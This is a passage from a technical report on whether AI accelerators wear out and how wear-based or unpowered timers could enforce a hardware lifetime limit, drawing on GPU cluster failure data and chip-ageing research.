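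The same arithmetic means most of the shift comes early. With *n* = 1/6, a transistor reaches 31% of its three-year shift on the first day and 89% after eighteen months. If the full shift is 50 mV, the third year adds only about 3 mV. The timer would have to detect that difference reliably to tell a two-year-old chip from a three-year-old one.

The circuit would also need to know the transistor's starting threshold voltage. Heidary and Joardar assume that manufacturing differences give new transistors a spread in threshold voltage of 20 mV (one standard deviation). Some new transistors would therefore have a higher threshold than others do after years of use. The circuit would have to compare the aged transistor's threshold with a stored starting value or with the threshold of an unstressed neighbour.

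Calibration is also difficult because a small error in the exponent *n* causes a large error in the timer's limit. Suppose a designer measures the shift after one week and uses *n* = 1/6 to choose the level for a three-year limit. If the true exponent is 0.15, the timer will fire after about 5.3 years, and if it is 0.18, after about 2.1 years. Temperature adds further error. In the version of the power law that Mashburn and colleagues use, the time to reach a given shift depends on temperature in the same way as in Black's equation, so the timer would be as sensitive to heat as a wire with the same activation energy.

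### Damage that does not heal

Two other kinds of transistor wear leave permanent damage. Hot-carrier damage occurs when the field along the channel accelerates electrons or holes enough that some enter the insulator or create defects at its surface. It mostly happens while the transistor is switching, whereas BTI needs only a steady voltage. Like BTI, it builds up gradually and shifts the threshold voltage. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* describes it as more common in n-type transistors, but Mashburn and colleagues describe it as more common in p-type ones.

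Hot-carrier damage might make a better timer than BTI. Its time exponent is typically between 0.3 and 0.7, so the timer's firing time would be less sensitive to errors. With an exponent of 0.5, a 10% error in *A* would move a three-year limit only to between 2.5 and 3.7 years. A timer transistor could switch at a fixed rate whenever the chip had power, and the damage would not heal while the chip was off. But a designer would need to know how much hot-carrier damage varies between transistors, and *Extending Silicon Lifetime* notes that there has been little research on this.

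Time-dependent dielectric breakdown (TDDB) is the failure of the insulator itself. Under a strong electric field, defects gradually accumulate at random places in the insulator until they form a continuous path across it. At this stage, known as soft breakdown, current leaks through and the transistor slows. The leakage heats the insulator and creates more defects, which widen the path and let more current through. In the final stage, hard breakdown, this feedback suddenly destroys the insulator and the transistor permanently stops switching.

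An abrupt, irreversible event makes a convenient trigger because the circuit doesn't have to measure a change of a few millivolts, but it is harder to predict when the event will happen. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* lists four common models of the time to breakdown, suited to different insulators, which differ in how that time depends on the field or voltage. A designer who tested at high voltage would have to choose one of them to estimate the lifetime at normal voltage.

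### How ageing depends on the work a chip does

A p-type transistor in a logic circuit ages while its input is 0 and recovers while its input is 1, so how fast it ages depends on the program and even on the data. *Special Session* (Kundu, Basu and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the reliability of AI hardware, concludes that nobody can accurately estimate how a new chip will age.

Kraak and colleagues simulated three years of ageing at 85 °C in a small 14-nanometre memory. The circuit that selects memory addresses became 6.9% slower when 20% of the instructions used the memory, and 9.2% slower when 80% did. If the slowdown grows as *t*^(1/6), the less active memory would take about 17 years to reach the 9.2% slowdown that the more active one reached in three.

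In simulations of an open-source RISC-V processor core, Mashburn and colleagues used software alone to deliberately wear out one chosen circuit path, shortening its life by a factor of up to 7.1 compared with ordinary benchmark programs.

Interrupting the stress also has a large effect. When the stress is on for half of each cycle, reaction–diffusion predicts 80% of the shift that constant stress would cause, but the measurements in the 2011 paper typically gave less than 50%. With *n* = 1/6, a timer that read the total shift would take about four times as long to fire as under constant stress according to the prediction, and more than 64 times as long according to the measurements. A timer that counted stress time would take twice as long. A designer could avoid much of this problem by keeping the timer's transistors under a steady voltage whenever the chip has power, though they would still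 recover when the whole chip is switched off.

In recent simulations, Heidary and Joardar found similar effects in a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that many AI accelerators use for matrix arithmetic. Stress was very uneven across the transistors in each multiplier and depended on the numbers being multiplied. Changing the sign of both numbers leaves their product the same but puts different transistors under stress. With an ideal choice of when to do this, the array lasted up to 75% longer. A practical version with three small selection circuits per multiplier extended the array's lifetime by 57% on average when the simulation included manufacturing differences. The simulated temperature was 25 °C, and an array counted as failed when one transistor had lost half its current.

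Sarmadi and colleagues simulated ageing in a complete neural-network image classifier built directly in 14-nanometre hardware. They rated ageing from 0% (new) to 100% (constant stress). At a supply of 0.6 volts, 20% ageing caused a 50% drop in classification accuracy because signals arrived too late. Errors can also appear within hours if a chip ages at a high voltage and then switches to a lower one, where the same amount of ageing causes a longer delay.

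The network in these simulations became less accurate but kept working. Sarmadi and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by adding noise during training, so that the network learned to tolerate errors. Earlier studies they cite improved the accuracy of aged hardware by slowing the clock. Ageing in an accelerator's arithmetic circuits would therefore be a weak limit on its use, since an owner who accepted slower or less accurate results could keep running it.

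## Do AI accelerators already wear out soon enough to matter?

If AI accelerators wore out within a few years anyway, nobody would need to build a lifetime limit into them. *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, from Tom's Hardware, says heavily used GPUs last one to three years, citing an unnamed Google architect. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced that estimate to an anonymous investor's social media post, which seems to quote a paid interview. The architect gave the estimate as an opinion ("I think") and provided no failure records.

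Operators of large clusters have since published such records. They show many failures, but few that permanently end a chip's life.

### Early defects, random failures and wearout

The failure rate of a fleet changes as the fleet ages. *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems*, a 2023 survey, describes the usual pattern, known as the bathtub curve. The rate falls at first, as units with manufacturing defects drop out. Failures then occur at random and at a roughly constant rate, until accumulated damage makes the rate climb. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) writes the failure rate *h* at age *a* as a sum:

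h(a) = h₀ + h₁ exp(−a/τ) + h₂ (a/η)^(β−1)

The constant h₀ covers random failures. The h₁ term covers failures from early defects, which become rarer over a time τ. The h₂ term covers wearout. The parameter η sets the timescale of wearout, and β > 1 sets how steeply the term rises.

Only wearout could work as a lifetime limit, so a measured failure rate means little until we know what caused the failures. For example, the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory completed 92–93% of the work in a 14-day series of stress tests before it entered full service, short of the required 95%. HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification* blamed the shortfall on bad solder.

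### What fails in AI clusters

Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100 GPUs and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It attributed 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs, including the links between GPUs, and 72 to the high-bandwidth memory packaged with each GPU. Tom's Hardware extrapolated from these 220 interruptions to a failure rate of about 9% a year. This rate is probably too high, because it counts every interruption as a dead GPU.

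Newer figures from Meta point to a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. High-bandwidth memory caused 22.9% of the interruptions, faulty GPU computation 7.4%, and memory on the GPU chip itself 1.2%. Most of the others had causes outside the GPUs, such as drives, network cables, software and maintenance, although some of the 18% attributed to PCIe devices (components on the server's internal connections) also involved GPUs.

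If each server held eight GPUs, these figures imply an annual failure rate of about 3% for GPUs and their memory together, and just under 1% for the GPU chip alone. However, the same paper predicts a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. That is nearly three times as many failures per GPU, and with the same mix of causes it would bring the combined rate for GPUs and memory back to about 9%.

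Faulty GPU computation used to be the top cause of interruptions at Meta. It fell to fourth place after engineers fixed specific problems and removed faulty GPUs. Removing a few bad units would not have helped so much if the whole fleet had been wearing out.

Failures were also concentrated in a few machines in a cluster of 504 newer B200 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counted 17 failures there in 55 days. Five involved the links between GPUs, two were memory errors and two were GPUs that lost contact with their server. The usual remedy for these faults is to restart the job, reset the GPU or reboot the server. Over 73 days, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a training job. Operators sometimes excluded a server because it was slow or as a precaution, so not every exclusion was a hardware failure.

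*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classified the incidents in 778,135 ByteDance training jobs over three months. GPU memory errors made up 0.3% of incidents and unavailable GPUs 0.1%. Engineers' changes to code or data made up 17.3%. The largest category, at 36.1%, was errors in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. These errors can have hardware or software causes, so GPU faults probably account for a larger share of incidents than the first two categories show.

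Studies disagree about which part is weakest. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) followed 1,168 GPUs on the Delta system in Illinois for 855 days and found that GPU memory went more than 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU hardware. At Meta, memory was the biggest problem. However, Cui and colleagues counted errors, mostly on the older A40 and A100, while Meta counted interrupted jobs.

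Delta's GPUs can also repair some memory faults by substituting a spare row of memory for the failed one. Staff consider replacing a GPU only if it repeatedly fails to find a spare row. The most error-prone component was a small control processor, and rebooting the server cleared its errors. On average, servers were available 99.5% of the time.

The highest rate comes from IBM, which reported hardware failures of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Compounded over a year, that is 22–46%. These failures included hardware faults of all kinds, and although many needed repair by the vendor, repaired hardware can return to service.

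None of these studies followed a fleet to the end of its life. They mainly measure early defects and random failures, and provide little evidence about when the chips will wear out.

### The failures on Titan

The best long-term record is from Titan, which ran 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs until 2019. Those GPUs are several generations old, but supercomputers are still a reasonable comparison because *Aurora* (2025) reports that failure rates on a much newer supercomputer are in line with those of large AI training clusters.

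Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that Titan had about one GPU failure a week at first, or 0.3% of its GPUs per year. The rate began to rise in July 2015. At the peak, after three and a half years of service, Titan was losing an average of 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU, equivalent to 23% a year and more than 80 times the early rate. By July 2017, Oak Ridge had replaced about 9,500 GPUs.

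Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* attributes these wearout-like failures to silver sulfide, which had corroded a resistor on the circuit boards, and not to the GPU chips. GPUs that ran hotter or did more work failed more often. The laboratory replaced whole GPU modules because the resistor was hard to repair. An owner who could not buy replacements would have more reason to attempt the repair, since the chip may still be sound.

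Even so, most of the GPUs did not fail while Titan was running. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 failed with uncorrectable memory errors and 1,127 lost their connection to the server, 22% in total. The remaining 78% probably include GPUs that Oak Ridge removed as a precaution, some of which might have failed soon if they had stayed in use.

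Cooling made a large difference to GPU survival. Goedecke read the published survival curves as showing that over 95% of the GPUs in the lowest part of each cabinet, closest to the cold air, survived three years. More than 90% survived six years in the best positions, and more than 60% did in the worst.

### How much of a fleet would survive

If a share *p* of the working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after *t* years is:

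surviving share = (1 − p)^t

The table uses four measured rates. The two for Titan come from Zimmer and colleagues, who compared the replacement GPUs with the old ones still in service. The two for Meta count interruptions as permanent failures, so they probably understate survival.

| Fleet | Annual rate *p* | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs, assuming eight per server | 3% | 91% | 86% | 74% |
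| Titan, replacement GPUs | 4% | 88% | 82% | 66% |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 9% | 75% | 62% | 39% |
| Titan, old GPUs | 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

If 9% of the remaining accelerators failed each year, someone who smuggled 100,000 would still have 62,000 working after five years and 39,000 after ten. Half would still work after 7.3 years and 1% after 49 years.

A constant failure rate does not limit any chip's lifetime, because an old chip is as likely to survive the next year as a new one. The Weibull distribution, a standard model of failure times, shows how this differs from wearout. It gives the surviving share at age *a* as:

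S(a) = exp[−(a/η)^β]

With β = 1, the failure rate is constant. With a higher β, the failures fall closer together in time. Suppose half the chips fail within three years. With β = 1, a tenth fail in the first five and a half months, and another tenth last for about ten years or more. With β = 10, the middle 80% fail between about 2.5 and 3.4 years. A deliberate limit would need a narrow spread like this, and none of the AI clusters has shown one.

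The formula's accuracy also depends on the value of *p*, and failure rates vary over time. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a sevenfold variation within one cluster of 16,000 A100s. Extrapolating from Titan's early failure rate would have led to a prediction that 98% of its GPUs would survive six years.

### Running a chip past its rated life

A chip's rated life is how long its maker designed it to work to specification. After that, the silicon starts to show wear, according to *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), and may produce wrong results without warning. But a chip does not stop working when its rated life ends, and its owner can do several things to keep it useful.

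One way to keep an ageing chip working is to run it more slowly. Gupta and Kahng report that ageing models for 90-nanometre chips add 4–5% to gate delays for three years of use and 10–15% for ten. If an owner ran a chip with the three-year guardband for ten years, signals would by then arrive too late for the original clock. Slowing the clock by about 5–10% would give them enough time.

The real loss might be smaller still. If ageing grows with the sixth root of time and ten years add 12.5% to the delays, three years would add about 10%, not 4–5%. A chip with enough guardband for three years would then have to run only about 2% slower after ten years. Gupta and Kahng do not explain how the models produced their figures, and modern chips will differ. But in both calculations the owner keeps at least 90% of the chip's speed. Better cooling would also slow further damage to the transistors and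 wires.

An owner can also organise work around unreliable chips. Zimmer and colleagues calculated from Titan's failure rates that a job on 4,000 of the old GPUs would average 11 hours between failures, compared with 57 hours on the replacements. They changed the scheduling so that the largest jobs got more of the reliable GPUs, and the old ones stayed in service. Training jobs save their progress regularly, so a failure delays the job without destroying its work.

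Salpekar and colleagues further reduced the time lost to failures by splitting a training job into groups of GPUs that can restart separately, so when one GPU fails, the other groups keep training. In tests with about 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three. They estimate that productive time would rise from 44% to 80% at that scale. Meta developed the method to train on very large clusters, but it would also help someone train on old hardware.

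Some operators retire machines long before they fail. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Aging Becoming Key Factor In Data Center Economics*, an executive at the design-software company Siemens EDA says that data-centre managers discard machines after three years because they cannot risk an outage. He suggests that sensors that track ageing could extend this to five years. An owner who can tolerate more downtime might also keep the machines longer.

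### When a working chip is no longer worth running

A chip's economic life ends when it is no longer profitable to run, even if it still works perfectly. *Obsolescence* (Babbage, 2025) cites *The Economist*'s report that the largest cloud companies typically assume four to six years of use in their accounts, while others consider two to three years more realistic. They disagree mostly about how fast newer chips make old ones unprofitable.

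*AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, supports the sceptics. Where electricity is scarce, an old chip takes up power that a newer one could use to earn more. Once its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output, it is not worth running. The efficiency gap between old and new chips is uncertain. The paper cites an index that rates Nvidia's Blackwell chips as roughly 25 times as efficient as older ones. By Goedecke's figures, the B100, a Blackwell chip, does five times the work of an A100 on twice the power, which makes it only 2.5 times as efficient.

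Nvidia replies that new buyers use old training chips to run trained models or for scientific computing. Princeton CITP doubts that there are enough of these buyers to support a five- or six-year accounting life. It cites the rental price of an H100, which fell from over $8 an hour to $2.10 in December 2025, when an A100 rented for $1.35.

Demand for old chips has nevertheless held up at the largest cloud provider. In February 2026, the head of Amazon Web Services said that the company had never retired an A100 server and that its A100 servers were sold out, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). Nvidia began making the A100 in 2020. Goedecke reports that Google has also said it runs eight-year-old accelerators of its own design at full utilisation. Both companies benefit if people believe that chips last a long time, but the hardware they describe still has paying users.

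The accounting dispute also matters less for a lifetime limit than for investors. Even Princeton CITP expects old chips to sell, but only at low prices, which would make it easier to collect many of them. The buyer would still need power, cooling, networking and people who know how to run the chips.

O'Gara and colleagues valued quick replacement for security, but it also depends on owners being able to buy something better. If a country or company were cut off from newer chips, its alternative to an old accelerator would be having none, so it could keep running the old one at a cost that would make a commercial cloud provider switch it off.

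## How can wear be turned into a timer that stops a chip?

Accelerators do not reliably wear out within a few years, so a designer who wanted them to stop by then would have to add a limit. Most published designs include a small part that wears out early and a circuit that senses the damage. Engineers have worked on such circuits since before 2008, often to catch used chips that dealers sell as new. They have built several pieces of these designs, but mostly for purposes other than stopping a chip.

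### Wires that break in turn

Gupta and Kahng's first design uses thin wires with short lifetimes. Current wears out the wires one at a time, each starting to fail only after the one before it has broken completely. The timer expires when the last wire breaks. Ten wires that last about 3.6 months each would give a limit of three years, and random differences in their lifetimes would partly cancel out.

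Another option is to wear out many long-lived wires at once and stop the chip when a set fraction have failed. This seems harder to build, because the wires would have to fail independently and the circuit would have to avoid using a counter.

The paper gives no circuit for passing the stress from a broken wire to the next. The only wire circuit it sketches is much simpler: a single wire feeds a buffer, which outputs 1 or 0 depending on whether its input voltage is above a certain level. As the wire wears, its resistance rises and the voltage across it changes until the buffer switches. Gupta and Kahng call this version trivial and admit that it does not account for heat or manufacturing differences.

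They do suggest how a full design could meet their four criteria:

- **Sensitivity to conditions.** The wires could sit in a corner of the chip, away from blocks whose temperature changes with the workload. The designer would also have to predict the surrounding temperature accurately, or compensate for it by heating the wires.
- **Manufacturing differences.** The wires could sit in different places and different metal layers, so that one local defect does not affect them all.
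- **Area and power.** Only one wire wears at a time, so the timer would use little power. The area depends on how many wires the designer needs for a sharp limit.
- **Adjustable lifetime.** The manufacturer could bypass some of the wires or change the supply voltage.

The advice on the first two criteria conflicts to some extent, since wires that share a quiet corner can't also be far apart.

*Detection of Counterfeited ICs Via On-Chip Sensor and Post-Fabrication Authentication Policy* (Kim, Tan and colleagues, 2019) develops the idea further with a timer that runs a constant current through several parallel wires and compares their resistance with that of a reference wire of the same shape. When the resistances differ by about 10%, the circuit outputs a signal that could lock the chip or some of its functions. A related patent application, *On-Chip Aging Sensor and Counterfeit Integrated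 Circuit Detection Method* (Tan, He and Huang, 2017), describes putting a barrier at both ends of each wire so that it wears separately from its neighbours. The reference wire carries current only during a reading, so it hardly ages.

Kim, Tan and colleagues simulated 1,000 timers with a target lifetime of one year. Even with a single wire, 99.8% failed within 10% of the target. But they assumed very uniform wires, with a lognormal spread of about 0.03. Dingari and Heskett's simulated aluminium wires had a spread of about 0.20, and with that spread only 38% of single-wire timers would fail within 10% of the target. More wires would narrow the range, but Tan and colleagues wrote that finding out how many are needed would require measurements on real silicon.

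The timer would be small. A sensor with ten wires takes up 100–500 square micrometres in an old 180-nanometre process, and five of them would cover 0.01% of a 5-by-5-millimetre chip. A shorter time limit takes more area because it requires longer wires, which fail sooner at a given current density.

### A transistor that weakens

Gupta and Kahng's other design keeps a p-type transistor under voltage whenever the chip is on, so that NBTI gradually reduces the current it can carry. The circuit periodically converts that current to a voltage and feeds it to a buffer. Once the voltage has dropped far enough, the buffer's output flips from 1 to 0 and the lifetime trigger fires. A higher supply voltage would speed up the ageing, and using several transistors in different parts of the chip would even out manufacturing differences.

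The difficulty is that the current changes very little. Gupta and Kahng assume that the transistor loses 2–5% of its current per year, and they suggest a buffer that reacts to a change of about 20%. At a steady 5% a year, a 20% loss would take four years. But in the ageing formula they quote, the threshold shift grows roughly as the fourth root of time. If the current falls in proportion to the shift and drops 5% in the first year, the total loss after three years is only 6.6%, and a 20% loss takes 4⁴ = 256 years.

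A three-year timer would therefore have to start with its voltage only a few per cent above the level that flips the buffer, or amplify the change. Gupta and Kahng mention both options. With such a small margin, a dip in the supply voltage could flip the buffer early, which is presumably why they place the circuit close to the power source.

Another version would make an old chip unreliable rather than stop it at a definite point. The falling voltage drives a circuit that changes the electrical bias of the silicon under the transistors. Some signals then travel too fast and arrive before the chip is ready for them, which causes occasional errors. An owner who checks results or repeats failed work might tolerate these errors.

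### How finely a chip can measure its own age

Other circuits can measure transistor ageing much more precisely than a simple buffer. The best known is the silicon odometer, which uses ring oscillators. These are loops of logic gates whose output keeps switching between 0 and 1, and they switch more slowly as their transistors age. *Silicon odometer* (2007) compared a stressed oscillator with an unstressed one on the same chip by measuring how often the two realign. They realign every 100 cycles if the stressed oscillator is 1% slower, and every 98 cycles if it is 1.02% slower. This method could detect changes 50 times smaller than earlier techniques could.

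In a journal paper of the same name, Kim, Persaud and Kim (2008) reported that their 130-nanometre test chip could detect a slowdown of 0.02%. Temperature drifts affect both oscillators, so their effects largely cancel out. A reading took two microseconds, which was too short for healing to hide the damage.

*An All-In-One Silicon Odometer for Separately Monitoring HCI, BTI, and TDDB* describes a later 65-nanometre test chip that measures three kinds of wear separately. One of its stressed oscillators ages from both BTI and hot-carrier damage and the other from BTI alone, so the difference between them shows the hot-carrier damage. A timer could use that difference to exclude the part of the ageing that heals.

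Even a precise measurement of wear gives only an imprecise estimate of how long a chip has been used. Ring oscillators slow down quickly at first and then more and more gradually. Kim, Tan and colleagues estimate that in an old chip, a 1% difference in frequency, which manufacturing variation can cause, may correspond to 30 months of use. At that rate, the odometer's resolution of 0.02% corresponds to about 18 days, which is fine enough for a limit of several years. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast a particular chip ages.

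Detectors of used chips have an easier task because they only have to tell used from new. Rossi, Tenentes and colleagues (2018) simulated how long a circuit block's power lines take to discharge when the block goes to sleep (*Recycled IC Detection through Aging Sensor*). This time increased by more than three times its original value after one month of use and by more than seven times after a year. The change is large but uneven, with nearly half of the first year's increase coming in the first month.

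*Silicon Dating* (Williams, Lind and colleagues, 2020) measures wear using the chip's static memory and needs no special sensor. Each memory cell has two matched halves and settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, depending on which half has the lower threshold voltage. A cell that stores the same value for a long time ages on one side and becomes more likely to start up with the opposite value. Because software stores more zeros than ones, the start-up pattern of the whole memory shifts with use.

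Tests of this method used commercial microcontrollers that had been aged quickly with heat and high voltage. When the software that had run on the chips was unknown, the method correctly classified 72.9% of those with the equivalent of five months' use and 84.1% of those with five years' use. These figures rose to 82.8% and 92.0% when the software was known. Most of the measurable change came in the first three to four months, so the method would be poor at telling older chips apart. It might still help an inspector check whether supposedly unused accelerators have been running.

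### Recording each use as damage

*Exploiting Accelerated Aging Effect for On-line Configurability and Hardware Tracking*, by You and Gu, describes a circuit that deliberately damages a transistor within seconds. Each damaged group of cells records one use. By comparison, the paper estimates that sensors based on natural ageing need between 15 days and a few months to detect use reliably. The suggested applications include demonstration chips that stop or lose functions after a certain amount of use.

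Each cell is a latch with two matched p-type transistors. When the circuit reads a new cell, small manufacturing differences between them decide whether the cell settles at 0 or 1. To record a use, a charge pump (a circuit that raises the chip's supply voltage) puts 2.2 volts across one transistor, twice the normal 1.1 volts. The circuit protects the rest of the cell from this stress by raising its ground level to 1.1 volts. After two seconds, the stressed transistor's threshold voltage has shifted by about 20 millivolts, which makes the cell more likely to settle at 1.

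A shift of 20 millivolts is too small to overcome the manufacturing differences in some cells. The circuit by You and Gu therefore stresses a whole group of cells and treats the group as written if enough of them read 1. It makes an error if a new group has that many ones by chance or a stressed group has too few. Twenty-two fair coins, for example, show at least 18 heads about 0.2% of the time. A higher cutoff produces fewer false records but misses more real ones, so You and Gu chose the cutoff that gave the fewest total errors.

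They calculated that about 22 cells per use would keep the error rate to 0.3%. In a more detailed simulation with 23 cells, 15 of 5,000 trials went wrong, which is also 0.3%. Three minutes of stress would reduce the number of cells needed per use to nine. All these results come from simulations of a 45-nanometre process, with an ageing model that You and Gu fitted to published measurements.

A lifetime limit could use one group of cells for each day of operation. Each cell takes up 11 square micrometres, so three years of daily records would need about 0.27 square millimetres with 22 cells a day, or about 0.11 with nine. Hourly records over the same period, about 26,000 hours, would need about 6.3 square millimetres with 22 cells an hour. Daily records seem small enough for a large chip, but BTI damage partly heals, and the first day's damage would have to stay readable for three years. You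 and Gu's model allows for some healing, but healing over three years would need to be tested separately.

This design is also closer to a counter than to a wear-based timer, because another part of the chip has to detect that a day has passed and switch on the high voltage. The wear protects the stored total, but not the clock or the write command.

### Destroying a key the chip needs

A timer's signal has to stop the chip, ideally in a way the owner can't undo. Cutting the power or the clock stops a chip only while the disabling circuit stays intact. Researchers at the University of Vermont have used deliberate wear to do permanent damage.

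*3nm Physical Unclonable Function with Multi-Mode Self-Destruction* (Hunt-Schroeder, Lin-Butler and colleagues, 2024) presents a circuit, made in a 3-nanometre process, that can destroy itself. The circuit is a physical unclonable function (PUF), which derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences between supposedly identical parts. The key exists only in those differences, so an attacker cannot simply copy it out of a memory. To destroy itself, the circuit applies electromigration and dielectric breakdown at the same time to the parts that generate the key. This permanently prevents the chip from producing the right key.

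The team demonstrated this destruction on test chips. In an interview with the Vermont newspaper Seven Days, Hunt-Schroeder said the damage is invisible from outside but leaves the chip inoperable. A user could trigger it with a code before recycling a device, or the chip could trigger it when someone tampers with it.

The Vermont circuit is therefore a disabling circuit without a lifetime trigger. It uses the same physical processes as a wear-based timer but speeds them up on command, so the designer does not have to predict when they would cause a failure in normal use. A separate timer could send the command. Destroying the key would stop an accelerator only if the accelerator needed the key to work, for example to decrypt its start-up code.

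### Timers that run without power

All the timers described so far stop when the chip is off, because electromigration needs a current, BTI needs a voltage, and You and Gu's circuit needs power for its charge pump. A limit based on calendar time needs a process that continues without power, such as the slow leakage of stored charge.

The leaking capacitor that Gupta and Kahng rejected would have needed about 41 microfarads for a three-year limit. A much slower leak would allow a much smaller capacitor. In a floating-gate device, the charge sits on a piece of silicon surrounded by insulator, and electrons escape only by quantum tunnelling. Rahman, Zhou and Chakrabartty (2021) report in *SPoTKD* that their tunnelling timers still work when the current is as low as one electron per second. At that rate, about 95 million electrons would escape in three years, enough to change the voltage of a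 15-picofarad capacitor by one volt. This is more than two million times smaller than 41 microfarads. WashU's *Quantum tunneling pushes the limits of self-powered sensors* describes a device from the same laboratory that works at one electron per minute, which would reduce the capacitance to about a quarter of a picofarad.

Engineers at Toshiba were already working on an unpowered timer when Gupta and Kahng wrote that they knew of none. Their patent application, *Solid-state timing device using a floating-gate transistor* (Watanabe, Kinoshita and colleagues), has a priority date of July 2007. In *Integrated Batteryless Electron Timer* (2011), Watanabe, Ushijima and colleagues trace such proposals to 1969, when inventors suggested using a radioactive isotope to change the charge in a memory cell. They write that this method seemed to keep time precisely, but that chipmakers would rather not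 work with isotopes.

The Toshiba timer starts with positive charge on the floating gate, which keeps a transistor switched on. Electrons slowly tunnel in and cancel the charge until the transistor switches off. A transistor like this could connect two parts of a chip, or the chip and its power supply, and disconnect them when it switches off.

Defects in the insulator, called traps, make the timing of a single cell unreliable. Electrons can use a trap as a stepping stone, and one trap makes charge leak about ten times faster. A cell that should hold its charge for ten years may hold it for only several months. Traps also come and go, so testing each cell at the factory would not solve the problem. Watanabe and colleagues connected many cells in parallel, so that current could flow until the slowest cell switched off. With enough cells, at least one is free of traps at any moment, and that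 cell sets the time.

The researchers built the cells in an ordinary 130-nanometre process and connected up to 320 of them. They fitted lines to measurements taken at room temperature and used these to calculate a timing error of ±5.8% after one month and ±3.8%, or about two weeks, after one year. Temperature remained an unsolved problem because, although tunnelling itself does not depend on it, heat makes more electrons available to tunnel and also affects the reading.

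Rahman and colleagues developed their timers to generate cryptographic keys, not to stop chips. According to their earlier work, a mathematical model matched the timers' output to within about 0.5% for more than a year, and timers of the same design on different chips stayed synchronized. The error in measured time could be larger, because the output changes more slowly as the timer ages. The manufacturer can set the starting charge after the chip is made, which would make the limit adjustable, but the design must then keep the owner from recharging the timer.

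Magnetic memory offers another way to keep time. Maruszewski, Duffee and colleagues (2026), in *Magnetic Tunnel Junctions for Timekeeping in Intermittent Computing Systems*, use cells that store a bit as the direction of a tiny magnet. They make the cells deliberately forgetful, so that heat flips the magnets at random. The circuit sets all the magnets to the same direction before the power goes off. When the power returns, it works out how much time has passed from how mixed the directions have become, which it reads from the electrical resistance of the array. The average time before a magnet flips is:

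τ = τ₀ exp(E / kT)

Here *E* is the energy barrier between the two directions, τ₀ sets the timescale, and *k* and *T* are as in Black's equation. The design measured gaps of up to 938 seconds (just over 15 minutes) with an average error of 10%. The researchers checked their model of the array against 21 real devices and simulated the complete timer.

A higher barrier would extend the range without using more energy, but going from minutes to years would make temperature a serious problem. If τ₀ is one nanosecond, a typical assumption, an average flipping time of three years at 25 °C requires a barrier of about 1 electronvolt. The magnets would then flip about 700 times faster at 85 °C. For an accelerator that is sometimes hot and sometimes in storage, turning the reading into a date would require a good record of its temperature, including while it was off. Tunnelling timers look more promising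 for a calendar limit because they depend less directly on heat, and the Toshiba team has already targeted periods of months to years.

### From test circuits to accelerators

The designs differ widely in how far researchers have tested them.

| Design | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of wires and weakening transistor (Gupta and Kahng) | Stop the chip after a period of powered use | Circuit sketches |
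| Parallel wires (Kim, Tan and colleagues) | Measure use and lock the chip | Simulation |
| Deliberately worn latches (You and Gu) | Record each use | Simulation, 45 nm |
| Paired ring oscillators (*Silicon odometer*) | Measure transistor ageing | Test chips, 130 nm and 65 nm |
| Memory start-up patterns (Williams and colleagues) | Tell used chips from new ones | Commercial microcontrollers, accelerated ageing |
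| Self-destructing key (Hunt-Schroeder and colleagues) | Disable the chip on command or after tampering | Test chip, 3 nm |
| Parallel floating-gate cells (Watanabe and colleagues) | Keep time without power | Test cells, 130 nm |
| Tunnelling timers (Rahman and colleagues) | Generate keys without power for the timer | Timers built; key exchange simulated |
| Forgetful magnetic cells (Maruszewski and colleagues) | Measure time without power | 21 devices built; full timer simulated |

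None of these works reports a chip that wore out on schedule and then shut itself down, and none reports a test on an AI accelerator. Kim, Tan and colleagues' wire timer comes closest to a complete lifetime limit, but it exists only in simulation. The parts researchers have built would also need redesigning before they could work together, since the odometers and the floating-gate timer were made with much older manufacturing processes than the self-destructing key.

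Engineers could resolve many of the open questions with a small test chip before modifying an accelerator. The chip would need a complete timer and disabling circuit, made using a current manufacturing process. Engineers would have to run many copies to failure under the changing temperatures and voltages of real AI workloads.

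## How sharp can a limit made of unreliable parts be?

Chips with a three-year limit will stop after different amounts of operating time, because the parts in their timers vary. A manufacturer would therefore have to state a minimum bound, which almost every chip must reach because an honest buyer has paid for that operating time, and a maximum bound, which almost no chip may exceed. The gap between the two bounds is called the window, and a sharper limit has a narrower window.

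Suppose at most 1% of chips may stop before the minimum lifetime and at most 1% may outlast the maximum. A fleet of 100,000 could then have up to 1,000 early failures and 1,000 chips that run too long. If lifetimes follow a bell curve, the window between the minimum and maximum must be at least about 4.7 standard deviations wide. Allowing only 0.1% on each side widens it to about 6.2.

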